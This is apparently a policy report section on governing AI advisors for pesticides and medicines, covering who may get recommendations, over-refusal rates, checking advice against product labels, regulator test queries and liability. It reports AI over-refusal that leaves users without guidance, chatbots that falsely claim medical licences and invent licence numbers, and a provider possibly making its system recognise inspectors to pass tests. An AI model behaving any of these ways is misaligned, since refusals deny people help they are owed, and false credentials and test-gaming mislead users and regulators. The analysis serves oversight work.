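| Insecticidal soap (home use) | Whether and how to use it, within the label | The same | The same |
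| Miticide X (farm product on general sale) | How it works, its precautions, and how to tell whether mites need treatment | Labelled rate and intervals for a stated crop | Product, rate and timing for a particular field, to check and sign |
| Paraquat (restricted-use) | What it is and why the law restricts it | Labelled rate, equipment and re-entry period, if the state still allows it | The same, with alternatives to compare |
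| Paracetamol (over the counter) | A dose within the label, after questions about age, other medicines and the last tablet | The same | The same, plus evidence on off-label uses |
| Propranolol (prescription-only) | What it treats and who should avoid it | Help following the prescriber's directions | Drug and dose for a described patient, including off-label uses |
| Oxycodone (controlled) | What it treats and its risks | Help following the directions, but no change of dose | Options for a described patient, with a reminder to check the state's prescription database |

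Limiting who gets AI recommendations may help more with a product anyone can buy, such as Miticide X, than with the most dangerous products, such as paraquat or oxycodone. A dealer or pharmacist also controls who gets those, whereas the AI advisor may be the last check before someone uses Miticide X. Limits based only on how poisonous a product is to people could also have allowed Wu's plan, because the main harm was to his crop.

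The Miticide X row is also the hardest to defend, because the system withholds an application rate that an uncertified grower could lawfully read on the label. A better rule might let the system give that grower the labelled rate on request, but require an adviser's approval before it chooses the product.

Advice not to use a pesticide probably doesn't need to be restricted, since a grower who waits a few days for mites to decline seldom endangers anyone else. But some patients who suddenly stop taking a beta-blocker become seriously ill, so advice to stop taking a medicine is as much a recommendation as advice to take more.

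### Counting unnecessary refusals

An over-refusal is a refusal of a request the system could have answered safely. In Doctronic's medical pilot, the company's doctors thought the software was too cautious on about 9 of every 100 requests. Those patients could still see a doctor, so the main harm was delay.

In the painkiller study by Kousar and colleagues, the checklist that stopped GPT-5.4-mini from approving prohibited doses also made it answer far too often that it couldn't tell. Someone with a headache who gets that answer about an ordinary dose of paracetamol may still take the tablets, but without any guidance.

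The 85% fall in Fable 5's biology fallbacks is harder to interpret because the figure covers all fallbacks, including justified ones. It doesn't show what share of the remaining fallbacks are mistakes.

Safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly on some technical work, based on Anthropic's own benchmarks. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and the company attributes the difference to Fable's safeguards. But the safeguards could still completely block the few tasks that a toxicologist cares about while barely changing the average score.

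A provider of pesticide advice should report refusals separately for different users and subjects. It could take 1,000 safe questions from growers and 1,000 requests it means to refuse, then publish how many of each it answered. Both numbers are needed because a provider could easily improve the first by answering everything or the second by refusing everything.

### People with no expert to ask

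Whether a refusal protects anyone depends on what the person does next. Suppose 1,000 farmers ask an AI advisor what to spray and it gives 10% of them harmful advice, 100 bad recommendations in total. If the system refuses and they all go to an agronomist who is wrong 3% of the time, the number falls to 30. If they all go to a pesticide seller instead, who is wrong 20% of the time, it rises to 200. These rates are invented, and the real ones would differ from district to district. A refusal that makes sense in Iowa could do harm in rural Bangladesh, where the public advisory service can't meet farmers' demand.

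Requiring professional verification would disadvantage smallholders most. Many have no certificate for a provider to check, and they may also have the least protective equipment and the least money to replace a ruined crop. Approval by a local officer is fairer if there are enough officers. Where there are too few, a provider could adapt Britain's rules for suitably qualified persons, who may prescribe a limited range of animal medicines in line with the label. An AI advisor could recommend lower-hazard products and non-chemical methods to any farmer, and refer only the more dangerous choices to an officer.

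Every limit on who gets recommendations should have an exception for emergencies. If a child has swallowed weedkiller, the system should immediately tell the parent to call the emergency number or a poison centre and have the container at hand, without first asking for a licence. In its terms, OpenEvidence tells people not to use its content in a life-threatening situation and to call 911. That is sound advice, but a frightened parent won't have read the terms, so the instruction has to appear in the answer. Giving it to everyone barely weakens the limit, because it contains no product choice or dose for treating a crop.

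### The privacy cost

A provider can't check a licence without learning who holds it. OpenEvidence asks for a name, email address, profession and specialty. Its terms let it collect data from users' questions and sell it to other companies in a form that doesn't identify the users. Anthropic by default requires Mythos customers to let it keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, though it is developing a system that would monitor data stored by the customer.

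Keeping records is useful because nobody can investigate a bad recommendation once the record is gone. But patients may be less willing than doctors to identify themselves. Someone who wants to know whether an addiction treatment interacts with another medicine might give up if they first have to provide a name and a photograph of the prescription. A verification company could reduce this problem by telling the provider only that the user holds a valid licence or prescription. Users should not have to identify themselves to get general safety information.

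### Models that anyone can download

All these gates work only if a provider controls access to the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without an account. The developer can't check that person's licence or location, or recall the downloaded copies if the model turns out to give dangerous advice.

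A provider may also lose control when other developers train new models on its system's answers. OpenAI forbids customers from building substitutes for its models this way, and warns that such training can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards.

Strict limits on the best systems could therefore push some people towards worse ones. In the painkiller study, the open model Mistral-7B approved about four times as many prohibited doses as GPT-5.6-terra, which users reach through OpenAI. Mistral-7B is small and old, and newer open models probably do better. But a patient needlessly refused by a good system may not know which models are better.

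Most farmers and patients will use an app rather than run a model themselves, and the business behind the app can check licences or arrange a professional's approval, whichever model it uses. A rule for whoever offers the recommendation would cover that business, while a rule for model developers alone might not. For the few people who run their own models, the remaining protection is the restriction on the product itself, which works reasonably well for paraquat but hardly at all for a weedkiller sold on an open shelf.

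## Can an AI advisor be held to the label?

A provider can confirm that a user is a certified applicator and still give that person the wrong dose. Label-binding checks the recommendation itself against the current approved label before the user sees it. In a 2026 study from Ghana, a similar system followed the official rules in 94% of simulated cases, compared with 62% for the same language model on its own. But this check can't establish whether the advisor identified the right pest, and most American pesticide labels are still in a form that software can't reliably check.

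### From a label to an answer

Giving a language model the label and telling it to obey doesn't work well enough. In the painkiller study, GPT-5.6-terra still approved some prohibited doses when it had the label's facts. A stricter design separates writing the advice from checking it:

1. The developer turns each label into rows of data. Each row gives a product, a crop, a pest and the limits for that use.
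2. When a user asks a question, the system works out the crop, pest, place and growth stage, and asks for anything missing.
3. It searches the data for products that allow this use and discards the rest.
4. A language model drafts a recommendation from the rows that remain.
5. An ordinary program compares each figure in the draft with its limit.
6. If every check passes, the user gets the answer. If not, the system corrects the draft and checks it again, refuses, or passes the case to a person.

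A language model suits the second and fourth steps because growers describe their problems in many different ways. Ordinary software is better for the third and fifth because it gets the same result every time it compares 30 with 24.

Suppose the label of the fictional Miticide X allows 16 to 24 fluid ounces per acre for twospotted mites on almonds. It permits two applications a season, at least 21 days apart and totaling no more than 40 fluid ounces per acre. The last application must be at least 14 days before harvest. A grower sprayed 24 fluid ounces per acre on June 17, the mites have returned, and harvest starts on August 10. The draft recommends another 24 fluid ounces per acre on July 29.

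| Limit | Label | Draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop and pest | Almonds, twospotted mites | The same | Pass |
| Rate per acre | 16–24 fluid ounces | 24 | Pass |
| Applications per season | 2 at most | This is the second | Pass |
| Days since the last application | At least 21 | 42 | Pass |
| Season's total per acre | 40 fluid ounces at most | 24 + 24 = 48 | Fail |
| Days before harvest | At least 14 | 12 | Fail |

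The corrected recommendation is 16 fluid ounces per acre, sprayed by July 27. The first draft looks reasonable because its rate is on the label, but the problem appears only when someone adds in the June application and counts the days to harvest.

The check still depends on what the grower reports. If the grower forgets to report the June application, or the almonds ripen a week early, an unlawful recommendation can pass the check.

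Label-binding would probably have saved Wu's sesame. If fomesafen's label didn't list the crop, the system would have discarded it before drafting the plan.

### Pesticide labels are mostly PDFs

For American pesticides, the hardest step is the first one, turning the label's directions into limits that a program can compare. The EPA publishes approved labels as PDF files, and a user may have to read several to work out one product's current terms, according to EPA's *Pesticide Product Label System* (2014). Software can search the agency's product records through the EPA's programming interface, but the limits still have to be extracted from the PDFs.

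*From Paper to Pixels* (Hovinga, 2026), a talk by a regulatory manager at Bayer, lists what a truly digital label needs, including agreed data fields, standard phrases and a shared vocabulary. The vocabulary matters because some labels list almonds and others list tree nuts. A program looking for products for use on almonds will wrongly reject those labeled for tree nuts if it doesn't know that almonds are tree nuts.

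The EPA has been working on structured digital labels for more than a decade. In December 2014, nine companies joined a pilot in which they built labels from standard sections and lists of approved terms, according to EPA's *Office of Pesticide Program Electronic Label (OPPEL) Pilot*. The agency was still promoting the system in 2022, when it acknowledged that it couldn't easily answer questions about existing registrations (EPA 2022). *EPN Comments on Structured Digital Content Labels* (2024), from the Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, calls universal participation a critical challenge. An AI advisor that can read only some companies' labels might recommend those companies' products more often simply because it can check them.

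In March 2025, the EPA approved its first two labels in a new uniform layout, both for metamitron, which growers spray on apple and pear trees to thin the fruit (EPA 2025). The layout makes information easier to find, but the label is still a document. *PPDC Label Reform Workgroup (LRWG) Update to Full PPDC* (Dreilinger, Hovinga and Arling, 2025) reports that an advisory workgroup recommended starting with voluntary labels of this kind and moving to fully digital ones later. The parent committee's charter then expired. In *AAPCO Meeting* (Messina, 2026), the head of the EPA's pesticide office told state regulators that the committee and its workgroups had to stop work until the agency renewed the charter. The EPA re-established the committee and asked for nominations in August 2026 (EPA, *Agriculture News and Alerts*).

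Some pesticide rules already run as code, though not for advice to farmers. *Digital Technologies to Streamline Pesticide Registration Processes and Field Applications* (Riter, Hovinga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Bayer prototype that checks applications from companies that want to change where they make a pesticide. It uses a decision tree with more than 40 branching points, so experts can concentrate on the applications that fail the routine tests. An AI crop advisor could likewise check routine cases by rule and refer those that fail to experts.

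American drug labels are further ahead. Since 2005, the FDA has required companies to submit prescription drug labels in a format called Structured Product Labeling, which the EPA's pilot also used. The National Library of Medicine publishes the files on its DailyMed website. Software can find the section on dosage or contraindications, and codes identify the active ingredient and strength. But the dosage section is mostly ordinary prose, so somebody still has to turn instructions, such as lowering the dose for patients with kidney disease, into limits.

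The European Commission has adopted new pesticide label rules, Regulation 2026/1123 (Clarksen, 2026, *EU adopts sweeping new rules for crop protection product labels*). They apply from January 1, 2028, and every pesticide must have a digital label by January 1, 2030 (UL Solutions). According to an earlier draft, digital labels could send the approved conditions of use to spraying machines (Council of the EU). But under that draft, a company could provide the label through what ALTIUS calls "a link or other machine-readable format" (*European Commission proposes new PPP labelling requirements*). A link to an ordinary web page would help a farmer with a phone more than it would help a program that has to check a dose.

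### Using AI to read the labels

Developers can build databases of pesticide labels without waiting for regulators. In *Project PESTICIDES*, by Kwon, Lo and colleagues, students used OpenAI's o4-mini to extract crops, pests, rates and safety information from about 5,000 EPA labels. At their average cost of 5.4 cents a label, processing all of the EPA's roughly 360,000 label documents would cost less than $20,000. City University of Hong Kong's *AI for farmers* describes a chatbot for farmers that draws on a similar database of pesticides sold in China.

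Accuracy is a bigger obstacle than cost. The students measured accuracy of over 90% in their own tests. If as many as one value in ten is wrong, a label-bound advisor will approve some illegal doses and block some lawful ones because it checks them against the wrong limits. A developer could have two different models extract the values from every label and ask a person to settle the disagreements. A person should probably check every value for the maximum rate and the days before harvest, since both models could misread the same badly formatted table.

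### What the Ghana study measured

*Pezego-HITL* provides the best evidence on how much each part of this design contributes. It tested five versions of an advisor on 1,240 simulated pest reports and measured how often the answer followed every rule. The rules came from official guidelines and a register of approved pesticides, and covered details including the active ingredient and the wait before harvest. The main tests used GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, and a repeat used an open model.

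| Version | Followed every rule, GPT-5.4-nano | Followed every rule, open model | Time within which 95% of answers arrived, GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 0.62 | 0.44 | 8.4 seconds |
| With document retrieval | 0.71 | 0.53 | 12.1 seconds |
| With database queries | 0.83 | 0.68 | 14.8 seconds |
| With a checking step | 0.89 | 0.79 | 28.6 seconds |
| Full system, which also reuses approved answers | 0.94 | 0.86 | 12.9 seconds |

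The largest gain came from replacing document retrieval with database queries. Document retrieval finds passages that resemble the question, so it can return one about the right pest on the wrong crop. A database query can limit results to products that the authorities have approved for this crop at this growth stage.

The scoring is strict. For each answer, a rule counts as 1 if the answer follows it and 0 if it doesn't, and the researchers multiply these numbers together. One broken rule therefore makes the whole answer score 0. The compliance rate is the average across all the answers:

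compliance = (1/N) × Σ (c₁ × c₂ × … × c_M)

Here N is the number of answers, M is the number of rules, and each c is 1 or 0. An answer passes only if it follows every rule, which is sensible because a correct harvest interval doesn't make up for ten times the right dose. If there were five rules and the system followed each one 98% of the time, independently of the others, about 90% of answers would pass (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904). With ten rules, only about 82% would. The study doesn't give the number of rules, so its 0.94 can't be converted into a success rate per rule.

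At a score of 0.94, about 74 of the full system's 1,240 answers still broke at least one rule, compared with about 471 for the bare model. A separate score for practical details, such as dose, dilution and safety instructions, rose from 0.78 to 0.95, so the full system didn't improve by saying less.

One likely reason for the remaining failures is that the checker was also a language model. The researchers told GPT-5.4-nano to look for unregistered products, excessive doses and local bans, then either approve the draft or report a violation. An ordinary program would be more reliable for any rule that only requires comparing two numbers. A larger model would probably make fewer mistakes too, but it would also do better on its own, so the other parts of the system might add less.

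### Reused answers and an AI judge

The last improvement, from 0.89 to 0.94, came with a memory of answers that agricultural officers had already approved. The system reused one of these answers in 739 cases, or 60%. It did so when the crop, pest and growth stage matched and a similarity score reached 0.83. The score gave the location a weight of 0.6 and the description of the damage 0.4, so when the location matched perfectly, the descriptions needed a similarity of only 0.575.

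Reusing answers made the system much faster but skipped the label check. If Ghana banned a pesticide tomorrow, the system could keep recommending it until somebody removed the stored answer. Running the label check on reused answers as well would fix this, and an ordinary program could do it almost instantly. The speed gain may also be smaller in practice if farmers' questions repeat less often than the simulated ones did.

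The compliance figures come from an AI judge, GPT-5.5-pro. The study tested it on 135 drafts that officers had reviewed. The judge caught 16 of the 19 that officers had changed substantially, missed the other three, and wrongly flagged two good ones. Those counts give an accuracy of 96.3% and a kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of about 0.84, but the study reports 91.9% and 0.77, so either the counts or the summary figures must be wrong. Because the judge makes both kinds of error, the true number of failures could be higher or lower than 74.

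### What officers changed in real drafts

Officers who know the area reviewed the same 135 drafts, which the system produced during their training sessions. They approved 102 without changes, made minor edits to 14, and substantially corrected the other 19 (14%).

Sixteen of those 19 corrections involved the choice of pesticide or the dose. Officers added products that local shops sell, or gave an exact amount for a knapsack sprayer, such as 30 to 40 millilitres. Nine involved safety, such as protective clothing, and nine involved scouting or non-chemical methods. Some drafts needed more than one kind of correction. Many of these changes made the advice easier to use rather than fixing a broken rule. A farmer who has the correct dose per hectare can still put the wrong amount in a knapsack sprayer.

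Approval doesn't prove that the other 116 drafts were right. An officer may accept a fluent draft without checking the dose, and officers in the study each supported nearly 1,500 farmers on average. In a survey, 14 of the 30 officers agreed that they had seen the AI make mistakes.

### When the label is out of date or incomplete

A check against an old label can be worse than no check, because it makes a bad answer look verified. In February 2026, the EPA approved three dicamba weedkillers for use on certain cotton and soybeans for only two growing seasons, as Messina reported. A database that records the approval without its end date will still list them as approved after those seasons. Labels may also start to change more often. A draft EPA policy would let companies change some label statements by notifying the agency, according to Mondaq's *What Pesticide Registrants Need to Know About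 EPA's Proposed Update*.

The approved label may also differ from the one the grower has. Dreilinger and colleagues describe the printed label as a subset of a master label, and states review labels separately, so a system bound to the master label could recommend a use that isn't on the grower's container. A label can also omit a permitted use. Metamitron's 2025 label covers apples and pears, but EPA's *Metamitron; Pesticide Tolerance for Emergency Exemptions* (2024) had already set a temporary residue limit for sugar beets because of an emergency exemption. A system that knew only the label would refuse a beet grower whom the exemption covered.

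Some American labels also send users to online bulletins that set extra limits to protect endangered species in particular places. Gaillardon (2026) reports in *ESA Field Reality for Retailers & Custom Applicators* that people who spray for a living may work on more than 50 farms, choose from over 100,000 products and need 10 to 20 separate checks a day, sometimes with no internet connection. Whether a spray is lawful can depend on whether the grower planted a cover crop last autumn, which no label database records. Gaillardon proposes a shared tool that would check all of this when somebody writes the recommendation. That seems the right moment, because the grower can still choose another product.

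Tank mixes make the check even harder. If one product requires 14 days before harvest and another requires 21, a grower who mixes them has to wait 21. Either label may forbid the combination, and a legal mixture can still damage the crop or weaken one of its ingredients. Checking each product only against its own label won't catch these problems, so the system has to recheck the whole mix whenever someone adds a product.

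### When the label can't decide

A recommendation can pass every check even if the diagnosis is wrong. If almond leaves are yellow because an irrigation line is broken, but the advisor attributes the yellowing to mites, applying Miticide X at 16 fluid ounces per acre is still lawful. The Ghanaian system takes the pest from an earlier identification step, and its checker doesn't verify it. An advisor could require evidence, such as a mite count above a threshold, before recommending anything, but the threshold would usually have to come from agronomists rather than the label.

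Holding an AI advisor strictly to the label would also prevent it from recommending lawful off-label treatments, such as propranolol for stage fright or a cattle antibiotic for a goat, and many of the pesticide uses that section 2(ee) of FIFRA allows. Any restrictions built into the advisor should therefore reflect what the law allows, not only what the label lists.

Some of those rules, such as the EU's fixed multiplier for withdrawal periods, are easy to encode. The American rule gives no formula, so the software would have to leave the withdrawal period to the vet.

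### Block the answer or show a warning?

When a draft recommendation fails a check, the system can either withhold it (a hard block) or give it and point out the problem (a warning). No published study appears to have compared the two for AI advice on pesticides or medicines. In *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that an AI farm advisor should refuse off-label doses and unclear mixtures and pass uncertain cases to a human, but they haven't tested the design.

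The nearest evidence comes from hospitals. In a randomised trial that Brian Strom and colleagues published in 2010, prescribing software almost completely blocked doctors from combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that can dangerously strengthen its effect. Doctors gave up the order in 57% of blocked cases, compared with 14% under usual practice. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients. Blocking an action evidently changes what people do, even when they have good reason to go ahead.

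Those users were doctors, who could judge whether the software was wrong. Farmers often can't, so a warning protects them less. Wu never noticed the warning in his app. A useful warning would appear beside the dose and name the broken limit, for example that the plan uses 48 fluid ounces per acre when the label allows 40. Even then, it seems hard to justify a system recommending an amount it has just found illegal.

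The response should depend on what failed and who is asking. The table gives one possible set of rules for the United States.

| What the check finds | Response to a farmer, animal owner or patient | Response to a licensed professional |
|---|---|---|
| Pesticide dose above the label's maximum | Block, and give the lawful dose | The same |
| Listed crop but unlisted pest | Refer to an adviser | Show the label's wording and the state's rule, and let the adviser decide |
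| Unknown harvest date or last application | Ask before giving a dose | The same |
| Label record that may be out of date | Ask for a photograph of the container's label | The same |
| Off-label use of a medicine | Refer to a doctor or vet | Warn, and ask for the reason |
| Extra-label drug in cattle feed | Refer to a vet | Block, because a vet can't lawfully order it either |

A system that blocks a recommendation must also offer the user an alternative. Before they had the Ghanaian app, 24 of 36 surveyed farmers had bought sprays from a local shop without any advice, and a bare refusal could lead them to do that again. For the grower with mites, the system can recommend spraying 16 fluid ounces per acre by July 27. If that date has passed, it can look for another approved product with a shorter wait before harvest, or explain how to tell whether the almonds can do without a second spray.

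## How could rules for AI advisors be enforced, and who would be liable?

A label check protects growers only if the provider runs it on every recommendation, and a regulator needs a way to confirm this. Software makes that easier in some ways, because it can record all its advice and answer thousands of test questions. But American authorities have so far mostly acted against chatbots that claimed to be professionals, and courts have hardly begun to decide who is liable when AI advice causes harm.

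### A copy of every recommendation

A California adviser may throw away a written recommendation after a year. An AI advisor could automatically store every recommendation with the facts the user gave, the model version and the label it used. A million records of 20 kilobytes each would take up 20 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. If a developer discovered that its model was recommending fomesafen for sesame, it could use these records to find every farmer who had received that advice and warn those who hadn't sprayed yet, whereas an agronomist who gives advice over the phone would have to remember whom to call.

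The same records can expose users. When the chatbot company Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026, it planned to auction its platform and the private chats from more than 21 million American accounts. Over 2.1 million of those accounts belonged to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), which announced that 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. Character.AI said in December that a buyer had won the auction and that user data, except that of under-18s, would move with the platform.

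A medical advisor's records would be at least as sensitive. A rule could make providers keep each recommendation and the facts behind it for a few years, let them delete the rest of the conversation, and forbid them to sell any of the data. Even then, a foreign provider might refuse to hand over its records, and when someone runs a downloaded model, no provider has records for a regulator to request.

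### How many test queries would it take?

A regulator can test an AI advisor without the provider's cooperation by opening ordinary accounts, sending scripted questions and comparing the answers with the product label. Researchers who make test purchases at pharmacies have to visit them one at a time, but a script could send an AI advisor thousands of questions in an afternoon.

Suppose a crop app breaks the label in 1% of its recommendations. The chance that *n* test queries all miss the problem is 0.99ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one violation, the regulator needs to bring that down to 5%:

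n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

So it needs 299 queries. Rarer violations take many more.

| True violation rate | Queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 299,572 |

The last row matches a claim by Pieces Technologies, which sells software that drafts clinical notes. The company advertised a severe error rate below 1 in 100,000. Texas called the figure "likely inaccurate" and settled with the company in 2024, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Pieces stood by its figure and paid nothing, Healthcare Dive reported. To support such a claim by testing, a company would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors.

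One violation may be enough to open an investigation, but if a licence allows an error rate of up to 1%, the regulator has to show that the advisor exceeded it. Suppose the regulator sends 300 test queries and finds five violations, or 1.7%. The true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 4%, so the company may have complied. If 3,000 queries produce 45 violations, the range narrows to about 1.1% to 2%, and the regulator can argue that the advisor broke the limit. At five cents a query, the larger test would cost $150.

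Marking the answers would cost more. The AI judge in the Ghanaian study wrongly flagged two of 116 acceptable drafts. At that rate it would flag about 52 of 3,000 faultless answers, so a perfect advisor would appear to break the 1% limit. Someone should therefore confirm each violation before the regulator fines anyone.

These calculations also assume that the queries resemble what users ask. Sending one question 299 times tests only that question. If the provider updates the model halfway through, the results mix two versions, so the regulator would need to know which version gave each answer and repeat the test after major updates. A provider could also program its system to recognise inspectors, as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests. Comparing test answers with stored answers to real users would help expose this.

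### Reporting harm and suspending a model

Wu had to go to a news programme to publicise what happened to his sesame. Pennsylvania residents can instead use a form, hotline or email address to report a chatbot that may be practising a profession without a licence, and the state has a 12-member task force to decide on enforcement, according to Governor Shapiro's administration. This probably works better for false credentials than for bad doses, because a user can see a false claim but may blame the weather when a wrong dose kills seedlings.

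California doctors must already report suspected pesticide illnesses within 24 hours, and the state could ask them to include who or what recommended the product. AI providers could also be required to report serious harm within a few days and search their records for other users who got the same advice.

Once a regulator confirms a dangerous error, it could order the provider to withdraw that model version, or only its advice on one herbicide. Because other apps may run on the same model, the regulator would also need a register of which products use which versions. If a foreign provider ignored the order, the regulator would have to turn to businesses in its jurisdiction, such as app stores, payment companies or a local dealer that promotes the app.

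### Fines and insurance

Complete records make violations easy to count, so the size of a fine depends heavily on what counts as one violation. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act allows administrative fines of up to $2,500 per violation, according to Health Law Advisor. Under a similar rule for AI advisors, a company whose app gave 100,000 recommendations and got 1% of them wrong could owe up to $2.5 million. If the regulator treated the faulty version of the app as a single violation, the company would owe at most $2,500. New York's stalled chatbot bill would allow penalties of up to $15,000 a day, Dechert reports. A daily fine gives a company a reason to fix an error quickly, but it doesn't depend on how many people received the bad advice.

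A large fine also achieves little if the company can't pay. Character.AI owed more than $50 million when it filed for bankruptcy, and the opening bid for its assets was $20 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Compulsory insurance would give injured people a better chance of compensation, and insurers might charge less for an app that checks its doses against the label.

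But AI advice is hard to insure, because one bad update can lead to thousands of claims at once. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. If few insurers will cover AI advice, requiring insurance could keep smaller companies out of the market.

### Chatbots that claimed to be licensed

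Pennsylvania's medical board has brought the clearest case so far, which began much like a test purchase. A state investigator opened a free Character.AI account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, described as a doctor of psychiatry. He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. The chatbot mentioned depression, asked if he wanted to book an assessment, and said it could assess whether medication might help. When he asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania, it said yes and gave an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by April 17, 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026).

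The state sued on May 1 for an order to stop the company. Under the state's Medical Practice Act, the state doesn't have to show that the chatbot injured anyone. Character.AI responds that its characters are fictional and that disclaimers accompany every chat, so users can't reasonably rely on the answers. But Cooley (2026) warns that a disclaimer may help show that a company knew the law. The fiction defence seems weakest for the licence number, which the chatbot gave in answer to a direct question about a real state.

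The company had until September 1 to answer the complaint, according to Troutman's *Compliance in the Wild West* (2026), and no ruling appears to have followed. Its bankruptcy pauses most private lawsuits but generally doesn't prevent a state from seeking an order to stop illegal conduct. Pennsylvania and other states have told the bankruptcy court that any sale must deal with chatbots posing as doctors, among other problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

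Other companies' chatbots make the same claim. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports a similar test in which chatbots on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. The reporter sometimes had to create the doctor character first, so the test shows what these chatbots will do when prompted but doesn't measure how often they mislead people.

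Authorities elsewhere have mostly used consumer protection law. The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, acted against DoNotPay for advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. The final order, approved in January 2025, requires the company to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop comparing its service to a real lawyer without evidence. In August 2025, Texas began investigating whether Meta AI Studio and Character.AI had misled people into treating chatbots as mental health tools (Law360, *Texas Investigates Meta Over AI Mental Health Services*, 2025). No outcome appears to be public. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe although the chatbot caused harm, including by giving dangerous medical advice (EPIC, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). That case is unresolved.

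Licensing boards have been slower to act. In June 2025, a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked the attorneys general and mental health boards of every state to investigate therapy chatbots, some of which had given made-up licence numbers. Pennsylvania's medical board appears to be the only licensing body that has since sued a chatbot company.

All these cases depend on misleading claims. Most of them would probably not apply to an AI advisor that made clear it was software and promised nothing, even if it told a grower to use ten times the right dose. No pesticide or veterinary regulator appears to have acted against AI advice.

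### Who pays for bad advice?

Some users and families have sued over the advice itself. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. In CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, David Rosenthal says the chatbot helped him choose medicines and told him the doses. Both suits accuse OpenAI of breaking the rules on who may practise medicine. OpenAI said in reply to a similar suit that ChatGPT isn't intended to replace medical professionals.

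An injured person may not win damages just by proving that an advisor had no licence. In a negligence claim, they generally have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused the harm. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court held that a chiropractor's lack of a medical licence didn't show that he had treated a patient carelessly, although the state later changed this rule for unlicensed medicine.

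Suppose a pesticide dealer's app, built on another company's model, tells a California farmer to spray fomesafen on sesame. A licensed adviser signs the recommendation, the farmer ignores a warning to check the label, and the crop dies. The farmer's carelessness would reduce the compensation, so if a jury put the loss at $100,000 and the farmer's share of the blame at 20%, the award would be $80,000. A warning beside the dose would probably reduce the award more than one in small print of the kind Wu never noticed.

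The adviser would have to meet the standard of a competent adviser, and trusting the software would be a poor excuse. But a company may find it convenient to have a person to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. An adviser whose employer expects hundreds of signatures a day is in that position.

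The dealer is the deployer, the business that offers the AI to users, and would struggle to blame the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger who got wrong information about refunds from its chatbot, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The model's developer has a better defence, since the dealer chose to use the model for pesticide advice and could have added a label check. OpenAI can't use that defence for ChatGPT, because it both develops the model and offers it to the public.

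If the adviser and the dealer were both at fault, California law would let the farmer collect the full $80,000 from either, so the one with insurance would probably pay first. If the spray also killed a neighbour's vegetables, the neighbour could sue too. The app's terms of use wouldn't bind the neighbour, who never agreed to them.

### Is a wrong dose a defective product?

American product liability law can make a company pay for harm caused by a defective product even if nobody proves that the company was careless. When the alleged defect is in the design, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. For an AI advisor, that alternative could include a program that checks the recommended dose against the chemical's label. As more developers build such a check, they will find it harder to argue that it is impractical.

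The injured person first has to persuade the court that the AI advisor is a product. The people harmed by the mushroom encyclopedia failed at this step. SoftwareSeni notes that the judge in *Garcia* let negligence and product liability claims, among others, proceed. But she treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, not the ideas it expressed. A wrong dose could fall on either side, because the missing label check is part of the design but the sentence stating the dose looks like expression. The case settled without resolving that question.

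### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI that people use online. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to cover older ones. The injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A company can't avoid this liability through its terms of use.

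Courts will be able to order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if it doesn't. A provider that keeps no record of its recommendations could therefore have trouble defending itself against a claim. The maker also remains liable for defects that its later updates introduce. If the maker is outside the EU, an importer or authorised representative may be liable instead. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial app can still be liable for the app.

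The directive protects farmers less than patients. It covers injuries and property damage, but not damage to property used only for professional purposes. A patient poisoned by a wrong dose could claim compensation, and so could the owner of a poisoned pet dog. A European farmer who lost a field of sesame, as Wu did, could not, and would have to rely on national negligence or contract law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025.

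The directive also doesn't count information as a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the error didn't make the newspaper a defective product. AI providers will probably compare their answers to that column, but the comparison seems weak for an app that calculates a dose from one patient's weight and other medicines.
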